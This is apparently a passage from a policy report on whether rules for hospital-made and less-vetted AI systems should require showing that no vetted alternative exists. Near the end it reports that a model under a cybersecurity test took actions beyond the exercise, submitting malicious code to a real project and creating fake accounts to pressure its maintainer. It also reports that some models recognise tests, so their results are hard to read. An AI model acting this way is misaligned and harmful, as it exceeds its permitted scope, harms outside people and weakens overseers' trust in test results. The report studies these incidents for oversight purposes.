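The reason for dropping the necessity test for diagnostics is harder to accept as it stands. At the start of an epidemic there is often no certified test for the new disease, so a hospital laboratory would pass the necessity test anyway. The necessity test becomes an obstacle only once a certified product exists. Supplies of that product may still run short, and the Coordination Group's definition of availability refers to legal access and does not mention stock. Counting a product as unavailable when the hospital can't get enough of it, as FDA may do in an emergency, could solve that problem. Supporters of the change could make a stronger argument that laboratories can respond quickly in a crisis only if they make their own tests in ordinary years and keep the staff and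 equipment to do so. That is plausible, but it treats hospital manufacturing as valuable in itself, even when patients don't need the product.

Nobody has measured how much either change would matter. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, its simplifications had no viable alternatives and the matter was urgent. It estimates that the quantifiable measures in the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year, but this does not show how many of their own devices hospitals would have had to replace with certified ones.

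Medical and laboratory specialists have generally wanted more freedom for hospitals. BioMed Alliance (2026), which speaks for European medical societies, wants patients to be able to use hospital-made devices outside the hospital, such as an orthotic for a patient with a disability. If lawmakers applied the same change to software, it could cover apps that patients use at home, which the current guidance excludes. This would be a considerable extension for AI, because hospital staff would not be there to notice a bad answer.

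Manufacturers have mixed interests. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) strongly supports simplification, which would make certification cheaper for the group's members. But a company that has paid for certification loses customers if hospitals can keep using their own uncertified versions for another decade, or can make their own diagnostics regardless of what is on the market.

Other critics are more worried about the vetting of commercial products. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps. The association would prefer to offer lighter checks as a reward to manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members sell independent checks, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their concern matters for the necessity test. The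 Commission would put some software into lower risk classes, have notified bodies examine the technical files of fewer low- and medium-risk devices, and change how the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices. CPME (2026), an organisation of European doctors, opposes the change to the AI Act's role. If certified software gets less independent scrutiny, a hospital gives up less by choosing its own, and the case for making it buy the certified product is weaker. Cheaper certification could also bring more certified products onto the market, so fewer hospitals could show a need.

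The changes are not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their common position in the Council on 8 December 2026, according to a TÜV-Verband statement from that day. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, so the ten-year period and the deletion for diagnostics could change.

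### Great Britain has no necessity test

British hospitals can already do what the Commission proposes for diagnostics. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, which the British regulator updated in January 2026, sets out two legal conditions for a hospital that makes its own diagnostic. The hospital must use the device on its own premises or in the immediate vicinity, and it must not transfer the device to another legal entity, even free of charge. Neither condition concerns alternatives, so a British hospital could build a test that a company already sells, for the same patients, without having to explain why.

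The exemption has a weaker legal basis for software. The British regulations contain no exemption for general medical devices, which include most medical software. MHRA still lets hospitals apply the exemption to these devices because its earlier guidance did so and hospitals have long relied on it. MHRA asks hospitals to follow its guidelines on leading practice and intends to put a formal exemption into law later. As in the EU, the exemption can cover a general-purpose model, because a hospital becomes a manufacturer when it gives a medical purpose to a product that is not approved as a medical device.

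Limits on place and ownership, like the caps on patient numbers in some countries' hospital exemptions, are easier to enforce than a necessity test but do not depend on need. They also keep a bad system within the institution that made it and has to deal with the consequences. But they suit software less well than equipment. A hospital may pay an outside firm to make its device as long as the hospital keeps enough responsibility and control. One firm could therefore build much the same triage model for fifty hospitals, each the legal manufacturer of its own copy. The model would then be in use across much of the country without certification, even though no copy had passed from one hospital to another.

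The MHRA may loosen even these limits. It is considering ways for hospitals to transfer devices to one another and to provide them for use in patients' homes. If it allows both, Britain will need another way to keep uncertified software from competing nationally with certified products.

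## Do other AI rules ask whether a safer option exists?

Europe's rule for hospital-made software is unusual among rules that cover AI. The table below lists six exceptions that let organisations use an AI system before it has been through the normal checks, or after it has failed to meet a condition. None expressly requires anyone to find out whether an assessed system could do the same work.

| Exception | Ground for it | Who decides | When permission ends |
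|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, emergencies | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | National regulator | After a limited period, while the assessment is finished |
| EU AI Act, older systems | The system was on the market before the rules applied | Nobody | When the design changes significantly, or in 2030 for public authorities |
| US federal agencies, waivers | Safeguards would add to overall risk or block critical work | The agency's chief AI officer | No fixed end, but yearly certification |
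| US federal agencies, pilots | The trial is small and short | The agency's chief AI officer | When the pilot ends |
| US autonomous weapons (2023 text) | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | No end date |
| US national security, barred companies | The relationship is necessary for national security | Head of the agency | After one year at most |

### Emergencies under the EU's AI Act

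The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Before selling one, a developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under *Article 46*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority that polices products on sale in a country can allow a system to be used before this assessment is complete. It can do so for "exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health", or to protect the environment or key industrial assets.

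The permission lasts for a "limited period" while the developer finishes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay. This makes it harder for the exception to become a permanent route to market, which is what happened with cannabis in Australia. But Article 46 sets no maximum period, so the permission could last a long time if the assessment is slow.

The authority must also conclude that the system already meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on training data and technical documentation. Article 46 does not require it to consider whether the user needs this particular system. During a flood, an authority would have to reject the only available system for finding stranded people if its documentation fell short, yet it could approve another system for a task that three certified products already performed.

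A cautious official could still ask about alternatives. The applicant has to submit a "duly justified" request, and it is hard to call the reasons exceptional if a certified product is on sale. But the official doesn't have to ask, and the applicant has no duty to search the market. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each permission, and they have 15 days to object. If a member state objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. A government might well object if its own industry made a certified rival, though the rival company has no right to be told about the permission.

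In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Discarding the output is a sensible safeguard for a list of suspects that nobody has acted on, but it can't undo a search the police have already carried out.

None of this would help our emergency department if its triage model counted as a medical device. For products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, Article 46 allows only the exceptions in those laws.

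### An exception that arrived before the rule

Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of the requirements it allows exemptions from. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. Article 46 is in a later part of the same chapter, as Prighter's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* shows, and the postponement does not cover that part. Until December 2027, a developer has little reason to request an exemption from requirements it doesn't yet have to meet, so there are unlikely to be any examples of how Article 46 is applied.

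The reasons for the delay show why a necessity test needs a working vetting system. Technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems they needed. If the Act had included a necessity test from the start, almost every applicant would have passed, because there would have been few assessed systems to compare theirs with.

Independently vetted systems may be scarce even after 2027. According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only listed use in which outside assessors have a role. Developers of the other listed systems will assess their own products. For those systems, Article 46 waives a check that the developer would have done itself, and a "certified" alternative may have had no more outside scrutiny than the system deployed under the waiver.

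### One sale before the deadline is enough

The AI Act's exception for older systems will probably affect far more people than Article 46. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a single unit is enough to qualify, so a developer that lawfully sold one copy of a model before then can keep selling others of the same design without further certification.

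A company that sells software for screening job applicants to one customer in November 2027 could sell the same software to a thousand private employers in 2035 without completing the assessment, even if every competitor had done so by then. No official would decide whether those employers needed it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

There is a reasonable case for some protection of this kind. Developers and customers acted lawfully when they made and bought these systems, and withdrawing them all on one day could disrupt services that people rely on. But these are much stronger reasons to protect existing customers than new ones. An employer buying for the first time in 2035 has no earlier investment to protect and could choose an assessed product.

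Frequent updates may limit the damage, since a significant design change makes the full requirements apply. Few companies will want to sell a language model from 2027 for long. But the rule gives a developer a reason to leave an old system unchanged when improving it would require an assessment. That is the wrong incentive if the design has a fault that only a substantial change would fix.

### The AI Act does have a necessity test for data

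The Digital Omnibus also contains a proper necessity test, but it concerns data. Checking whether an AI system treats ethnic groups differently can require sensitive personal information. The new Article 4a lets a developer use such information only if the check "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The developer must record why other data would not have been enough.

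This short provision states which alternative must be considered, uses the word "effectively" to set how well it must work, and requires written reasons. Its purpose is to limit intrusion on privacy, like the test the EDPS applies to public bodies, and the developer makes the first judgment itself. Still, EU legislators were willing to make AI developers consider alternatives when privacy was at stake, and they could have added a similar sentence about assessed systems to Article 46.

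### Waivers for American federal agencies

The director of the president's Office of Management and Budget set rules for American federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a chance to appeal. The rules do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

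Most of this vetting happens inside the agency. An independent reviewer must look at the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. A system can therefore comply without ever having had an outside assessment.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safeguards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the safeguard "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground could apply if, for example, a wildfire-warning model was ready but its appeals process was not, and waiting would leave people in danger. The officer would be comparing using the model now with using it later, not with using a different product.

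The second ground comes closer to a necessity test. If an assessed product could keep the agency's work going, the safeguards on an unassessed one are hardly blocking that work. A conscientious officer might reason this way, but the memorandum doesn't require it. The closest requirement is in the impact assessment, where the agency must compare the expected benefit with its existing processes and consider the effects of not using AI. But the officer may waive the impact assessment too.

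The emergency department of a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital could ask for a waiver to use an untested triage model. The VA's chief AI officer could grant it without checking whether a tested model was for sale, though FDA's rules on medical devices might still keep the hospital from using the untested one.

The chief AI officers who decide on waivers must also, in the memorandum's words, "champion their agency's AI goals". They are therefore not neutral, though they don't profit from a waiver as a cannabis clinic profits from a prescription. To balance this, Vought forbids them to delegate the decision to junior staff. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence for it, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. Publication is a strength because it lets outsiders question those reasons. The officers must also certify every year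 that each waiver is still valid, but there is no limit on how many times they can do so.

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are "of limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. People who may interact with the system should be able to opt out when possible. The memorandum sets no maximum length or number of people for a pilot, so an agency has some freedom to call the first year of a large programme a pilot.

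### Few waivers, and easier ways out

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It reported that most agencies' published lists of AI uses didn't mention waivers, and a few listed them as an option but never used them. The National Archives had said it would grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

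FedScoop describes a waiver at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer waived independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The entry FedScoop quotes shows that the officer reported the waiver to OMB, but it gives no reason for the waiver. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the safeguards would not have applied even without the waiver.

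Agencies had easier ways to avoid the safeguards than using waivers, so the low number of waivers doesn't necessarily show that agencies treat them as a last resort. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both of them versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported on the safeguards for the 90 that remained in use.

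Some of these changes were probably right. An office assistant that drafts emails is not obviously a basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and the rules call for stopping a system that doesn't comply. Among other agencies, NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact system, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted an updated list. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by face.

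If AI rules included a necessity test, agencies could avoid it in the same ways. An official who can call a system low-impact never has to explain why no vetted alternative would do. The Belgian hospitals had a similar but more innocent problem, since many couldn't tell whether their software was a medical device. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. That would make sense if OMB started challenging the classifications.

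### Urgent military need

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior review of these weapons, except for some defensive and non-lethal types. Three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. At the second stage they verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, that the weapon has undergone realistic tests, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

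The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of four senior officials can request a waiver, and all four take part in the review at one stage or the other, so an official who should be judging the weapon can ask to skip the review. The directive sets no end date for a waiver and does not require anyone to complete the review later. However, the directive's separate testing rules still apply, so the weapon would be less vetted but not wholly untested.

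An urgent need doesn't always make a less-vetted system necessary. A base under drone attack may urgently need a better defence while an approved system that would provide it sits in a warehouse. FDA's emergency rule for medical products addresses this by requiring both an emergency and the lack of an adequate approved alternative, whereas the Pentagon's rule requires only the emergency.

Defenders of the waiver could say that the approved alternative may be a crewed vehicle that puts more soldiers at risk. That is a good reason for finding an alternative inadequate, and a necessity test could allow for it. They could also say that soldiers under fire don't have time to look for alternatives. This objection is weaker because the Pentagon, unlike a hospital searching a large commercial market, approves its own weapons and should already know which ones it has.

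Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes. When reporters later asked about particular weapons, the Pentagon declined to comment, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

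Congress has since required some disclosure. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. The directive doesn't require officials to state a duration. The law doesn't specifically require them to list the approved weapons they considered, but a committee could ask.

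### "Necessary" for national security

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put at early September. The memorandum's general aim is to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence, and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

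The same memorandum creates its own exception, whose wording is the closest of the six to a necessity test. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agency heads may allow exceptions where the relationship with the company is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". An exception can last at most a year, and the agency head must report it to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

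The memorandum doesn't define "necessary" or require an agency to approach other suppliers first, though in ordinary English a relationship is necessary only if nothing else will do. Its examples of possible exceptions include urgent operations, test arrangements and sharing intelligence about threats, and some of these sound useful but not indispensable.

This exception also concerns the company's conduct rather than the vetting of its product. A barred company might make the most thoroughly tested model available, and granting the exception would then let in the better-vetted system. Still, the exception is limited to one year, so the agency has to make its case again as the market changes. The White House also told defence and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. If they do, an agency should find it harder each year to argue that only the barred company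 can do the work.

Another part of the memorandum does make agencies consider an alternative. They may customise AI or build their own where a commercial product "is not appropriate due to security or mission limitations". European rules similarly favour marketed medical devices over hospital-made ones, but they do so because the marketed device has normally had a check that the hospital's own has not. Under the American rule, these agencies must test all AI they adopt, whether bought or built, and commercial products take priority even if no independent body has assessed them.

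## Can anyone show that no safer vetted AI system exists?

If the EU's emergency exception or the American waivers did require a search for vetted alternatives, the applicant would have to show that none is adequate. Our emergency department might write that "no certified product can safely rank our patients". The department would then be claiming that it looked everywhere a suitable product might be, that every product it found fails on these patients, and that the failures are serious enough to justify using an uncertified model. A certified product that only requires two extra clicks from the nurse would not meet that last condition.

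A record of the search supports the claim that the department missed nothing, and a test on patients supports the claim that the certified products fail. The claim that they fail too much depends on a judgment about harm, which data cannot settle.

A necessity test normally requires showing only that no certified product is adequate. A department that prefers the new model will often go further and claim that none is *safer*, which is much harder to prove.

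### What a failed search is worth

A single suitable product disproves the claim that no certified product will do, so proving the claim requires checking every certified product. Device registers such as Eudamed make this task finite in principle, but a hospital that searches for "triage" may miss a product whose maker calls it "acuity scoring" or "patient flow".

How far a failed search should persuade anyone depends on the chance that it would have found a suitable product if there was one. Call that chance s, and let p be the probability, before the search, that such a product exists. After the search has failed, the probability is

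p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there was an even chance, before any search, that a safer vetted product existed. If one hospital's search had a 90% chance of finding it, coming up empty lowers the probability that it exists to 9%. If another hospital spent ten minutes on the web and had a 30% chance, the probability is still 41%. Both hospitals can truthfully write "we searched and found nothing". That statement is almost worthless as evidence, even if true, unless they also recorded where and when they looked, what terms they used, which products turned up and why they rejected each one, because a reader can't otherwise tell the two searches apart.

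Even a large search can miss things. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to find every case in which a model had broken into outsiders' computers during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that they believed could have involved internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, they found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to scan, and a hospital could make a similar one by searching the wrong category of a register.

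Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. It found no others as severe. A hospital could similarly check whether its search turns up certified products it already knows about, although that can't show how well the search finds unfamiliar ones.

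### How many patients does a comparison take?

Suppose the department has found a certified product and wants to show that it fails. A system makes a serious error when it leaves someone who needs immediate care to wait. If the certified product makes serious errors with 2% of patients and the new model with 1%, the department would care about the doubled risk, but it would be hard to detect. With 500 patients per system, the expected result is ten errors against five, and chance alone could easily produce that gap.

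Researchers conventionally want a test that finds a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and that detects a real one of the expected size 80% of the time (its "power"). For two error rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of patients each system then needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients per system. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, smaller gaps require many more patients. Telling 1.5% from 1% takes about 7,700 per system.

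A test with 500 patients per system would miss the difference between 2% and 1% about three times in four. Someone who wants to make the systems look equally safe can therefore usually do so by running a small test and reporting "no significant difference".

To show that no certified product is safer, the department would have to rule out a meaningful disadvantage for its own model. If both systems really had a 1% error rate, ruling out a disadvantage of half a percentage point with the usual 80% power would take about 6,200 patients per system. It would also have to do this for every certified product on the market. With five of them, and an 80% chance of success against each, the chance of succeeding against all five is only about a third if the results are independent. (They would be somewhat correlated, because the same new model appears in every comparison.)

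The adequacy question requires less testing. Suppose the department decides beforehand that a serious-error rate above 1% is unacceptable. It then has to test only the certified product. If that product's true rate is 2%, a test on about 980 patients would have an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 1%. The department doesn't need to show anything about the new model at this stage, because a benefit-risk test covers that.

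Very rare errors raise a different problem, since a test may contain none at all. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Zero failures in 3,000 cases therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A hospital group that used a system with that record to rank 500,000 patients a year could still see up to 500 serious errors a year. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the same general point from participants, who said that a system with a low error rate measured before sale can still put many patients at risk when used at scale.

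These numbers apply to each group of patients separately. An average over all children could hide a serious fault, such as the weakness with adolescents that Narang and colleagues found. If infants make up 3% of a department's visits, the department needs records of about 77,000 visits to find 2,300 infants. One hospital will rarely have that many records, but a national programme might.

### What exactly is the department comparing?

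A drug's molecule stays the same from year to year, and its authorisation names the disease it treats. For a medical device, the nearest equivalent to that named disease is the "intended purpose", the maker's official account of what the device does, for whom, in what setting, and how its output should influence decisions. Someone looking for alternatives needs that account to know which products to consider.

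Language models fit this scheme badly. The Airlock is a programme in which the British regulator, the MHRA, works through its rules with real AI products. Its February 2026 workshop brought together regulators, companies, clinicians and patient representatives, whose views are not MHRA policy. They discussed two products near the edge of the definition. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes, and it was hard to say when it stops documenting and starts supporting a diagnosis. Nu, a health coach, counts as a wellness tool, but its maker, Numan, planned to have it explain people's own blood test results.

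MHRA reports that participants thought the phrasing of a model's output mattered. The output "You may have this disease" leaves the decision with the user, they said, whereas "You have this disease" is medical advice and probably makes the product a medical device. If they are right, one line in a prompt could change whether a product is legally a medical device. They concluded that a product's status should depend on what it does and the risks it poses, and that a maker's stated intent or a disclaimer was not enough.

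Because of this, a market search can miss a general-purpose model that may be able to rank patients but that its developer has never described as medical. It can also turn up a certified note-taking product, built on a similar model, that may be able to rank patients but that nobody has assessed for that use. The department shouldn't count that product as a vetted comparator, because it is as unassessed for triage as the model the department wants to use.

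An entry in a register does not prove independent vetting either. TORTUS's maker itself declared the product to be in Class I, the lowest risk class. Participants worried that buyers read self-certification as a mark of quality, and wanted MHRA to explain that a device's class is not a "quality stamp". A hospital could therefore reject its own model in favour of a "vetted" product that only the manufacturer has checked.

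A test result applies only to one version of a model, used with one prompt and inside one piece of surrounding software that decides what the model sees and what happens to its answer. For this reason, the workshop's participants wanted makers to monitor models and prompts together with clinical outcomes. If a comparison takes four months and the developer changes the model every three, the result is out of date by the time the comparison is finished.

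The certified product will usually change more slowly, since a substantial change to its purpose can require a new assessment. The claim "the certified product fails on these children" is therefore likely to stay true for longer than "our model is better". This is another reason to base a necessity case on the certified product's shortcomings, though its maker may fix them in a later version.

### Two systems, one set of patients

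AI systems are much easier to compare than drugs in one respect. A hospital can have any number of them rank the same past patients, whereas doctors can't test two drugs separately on the same heart attack. The comparison costs little beyond the computing and, if a vendor agrees, a trial licence.

Using the same patients also makes the comparison more efficient. Patients whom both systems rank correctly, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better. The sample size depends on d, the share of patients with whom exactly one of the systems makes a serious error:

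n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two systems have error rates of 2% and 1% and their errors are unrelated, d (the share of patients for whom exactly one system is wrong) is about 3%. The department then needs about 2,300 patients in total, instead of 2,300 for each system. If the better system errs only with patients whom the other also gets wrong, d is 1% and about 800 patients are enough. The true value of d is probably between 1% and 3%, because some patients are hard for any system.

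Establishing the right ranking takes the most work. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every record, they need a total of 383 hours for 2,300 patients. If they only want to know which system is safer, they can skip every patient to whom both systems gave the same rank. If the systems disagree about 15% of patients, that leaves 345 records, which take about 58 hours. A group of hospitals could easily share that work. But the clinicians would also have to check at least a sample of the cases where the systems agreed if they wanted to measure either system against a fixed limit, since both may have been wrong.

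Outcomes in past cases can be misleading. A patient whom nurses ranked as urgent and doctors treated quickly may have gone home well the next day. Judged by that outcome, the patient seems to have been able to wait, and a system that would have left them waiting seems to have been right. Clinicians who review the record should therefore judge what the patient needed on arrival, without knowing the outcome.

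Old records also don't show how staff react to the system. The Airlock participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians come to trust an accurate system and stop checking its notes, so the human check weakens while people are relying on it. Completed records don't test how well a model performs in a live conversation, where Srirag and colleagues saw scores fall. A comparison on past cases can show that a certified product is clearly inadequate or clearly good enough, but it can't settle close calls about live use.

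### Is the vetted system safer?

A necessity test assumes that a vetted system is preferable when it can do the job. The value of vetting depends on how many bad products it catches. Suppose one in ten unassessed triage products is dangerous. If assessors catch eight in ten of the dangerous ones and pass all the sound ones, about 2% of approved products are dangerous. If they catch only three in ten, about 7% are, and approval is weak evidence that a product is safer than an unassessed one.

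Vetting also takes time, so the vetted system will usually be the older one. Some of the best recent evidence on whether older systems are safer comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

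In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through the same 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model had held back.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
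|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
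| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

None of these models is certified for anything, so the results don't compare vetted systems with less-vetted ones, but they do show how much the attack rate can depend on the model version. If an authority had certified Mythos 5 in July, a rule that always preferred the certified model would have kept users away from successors that almost never attempted the attack. The same rule would have helped with OpenAI's models, because their attack rate rose from one model to the next. (GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.) The table therefore doesn't support a general rule of preferring either the newer model or the one already tested.

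The zeros may also understate the risk. Even 300 independent runs without an attack would show only that the rate is below about 1%, and repeated runs of the same exercises aren't fully independent. Practical obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 didn't attack, so it might well attack without them.

The improvement in the newer Claude models is also ambiguous. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better because they had better dispositions or because they recognised the test.

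They also found a reason to distrust any assessment that consists of asking a model questions. In a replay of the original incident, they edited the summary that Mythos 5 was working from, adding up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four signs, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 signs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, though it should presumably be zero.

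This matters less for a triage model. A system that only ranks patients can do little except rank them well or badly, and assessors with enough records can measure how well it does so whether or not the model recognises a test. For narrow uses like this, competent vetting probably makes a system safer on average. That is less certain for AI agents that work for hours with access to other people's computers, because their most dangerous behaviour may not appear in a test.

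### When the assessors can't settle it either

Outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show that careful vetting can leave much unresolved. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

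METR staff reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They took on the work before Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators and did not have the access to information that the announcement described. Reviewers in that position can judge whether the company's argument is coherent, but must take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

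More access helps, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR received extensive private data for an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning. Researchers on both sides also remained quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings.

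More fundamentally, nobody has agreed on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra concludes that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims while companies don't make claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

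For such systems, neither a department or agency nor the maker of a vetted alternative can show which system is safer. The outcome of a necessity test would then depend almost entirely on which side has to prove its case. For a triage tool, by contrast, a few thousand shared records and a week or two of clinicians' time could be enough to answer much of the question.

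## When would the test prevent more harm than it causes?

Even with good evidence, the people who apply a necessity test will mistakenly let some hospitals use a less-vetted system when an adequate vetted one was available, and stop others that had no alternative. The test is worth having only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the wrong refusals and the cost of the reviews.

### A gate with two kinds of error

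Imagine that 100 hospitals propose to use a less-vetted AI system. Seventy have an adequate vetted alternative and 30 do not. When reviewers stop one of the 70, it uses the vetted system instead, which prevents h = 2 units of harm on average. When they wrongly stop one of the 30, its patients go without the AI system, which causes 5 units of harm. Each review takes staff time equivalent to 0.2 units of harm, or 20 units for all 100. The numbers are only for illustration.

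If reviewers stop a share s of the 70 and a share f of the 30, then

net benefit = 70·s·h − 30·f·5 − 20

| Gate | s | f | h | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | +77 |
| Rubber stamp | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | −13 |
| Overstrict | 0.95 | 0.6 | 2 | +23 |
| Competent, but the less-vetted systems are better | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1 | −91 |

The competent gate stops 56 of the 70 hospitals and wrongly stops three of the 30. It saves 112 units, loses 15 through wrong refusals and uses 20 on reviews. The rubber stamp also uses 20 units on reviews but saves only 7. The overstrict gate stops ten or eleven more of the 70 than the competent one, which saves another 21 units, but it also wrongly stops 15 more of the 30, which loses another 75.

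In the last row, the less-vetted systems are safer than the vetted ones, so every correct application of the rule does harm. Better reviewers would increase that harm by steering more hospitals towards the more dangerous vetted systems.

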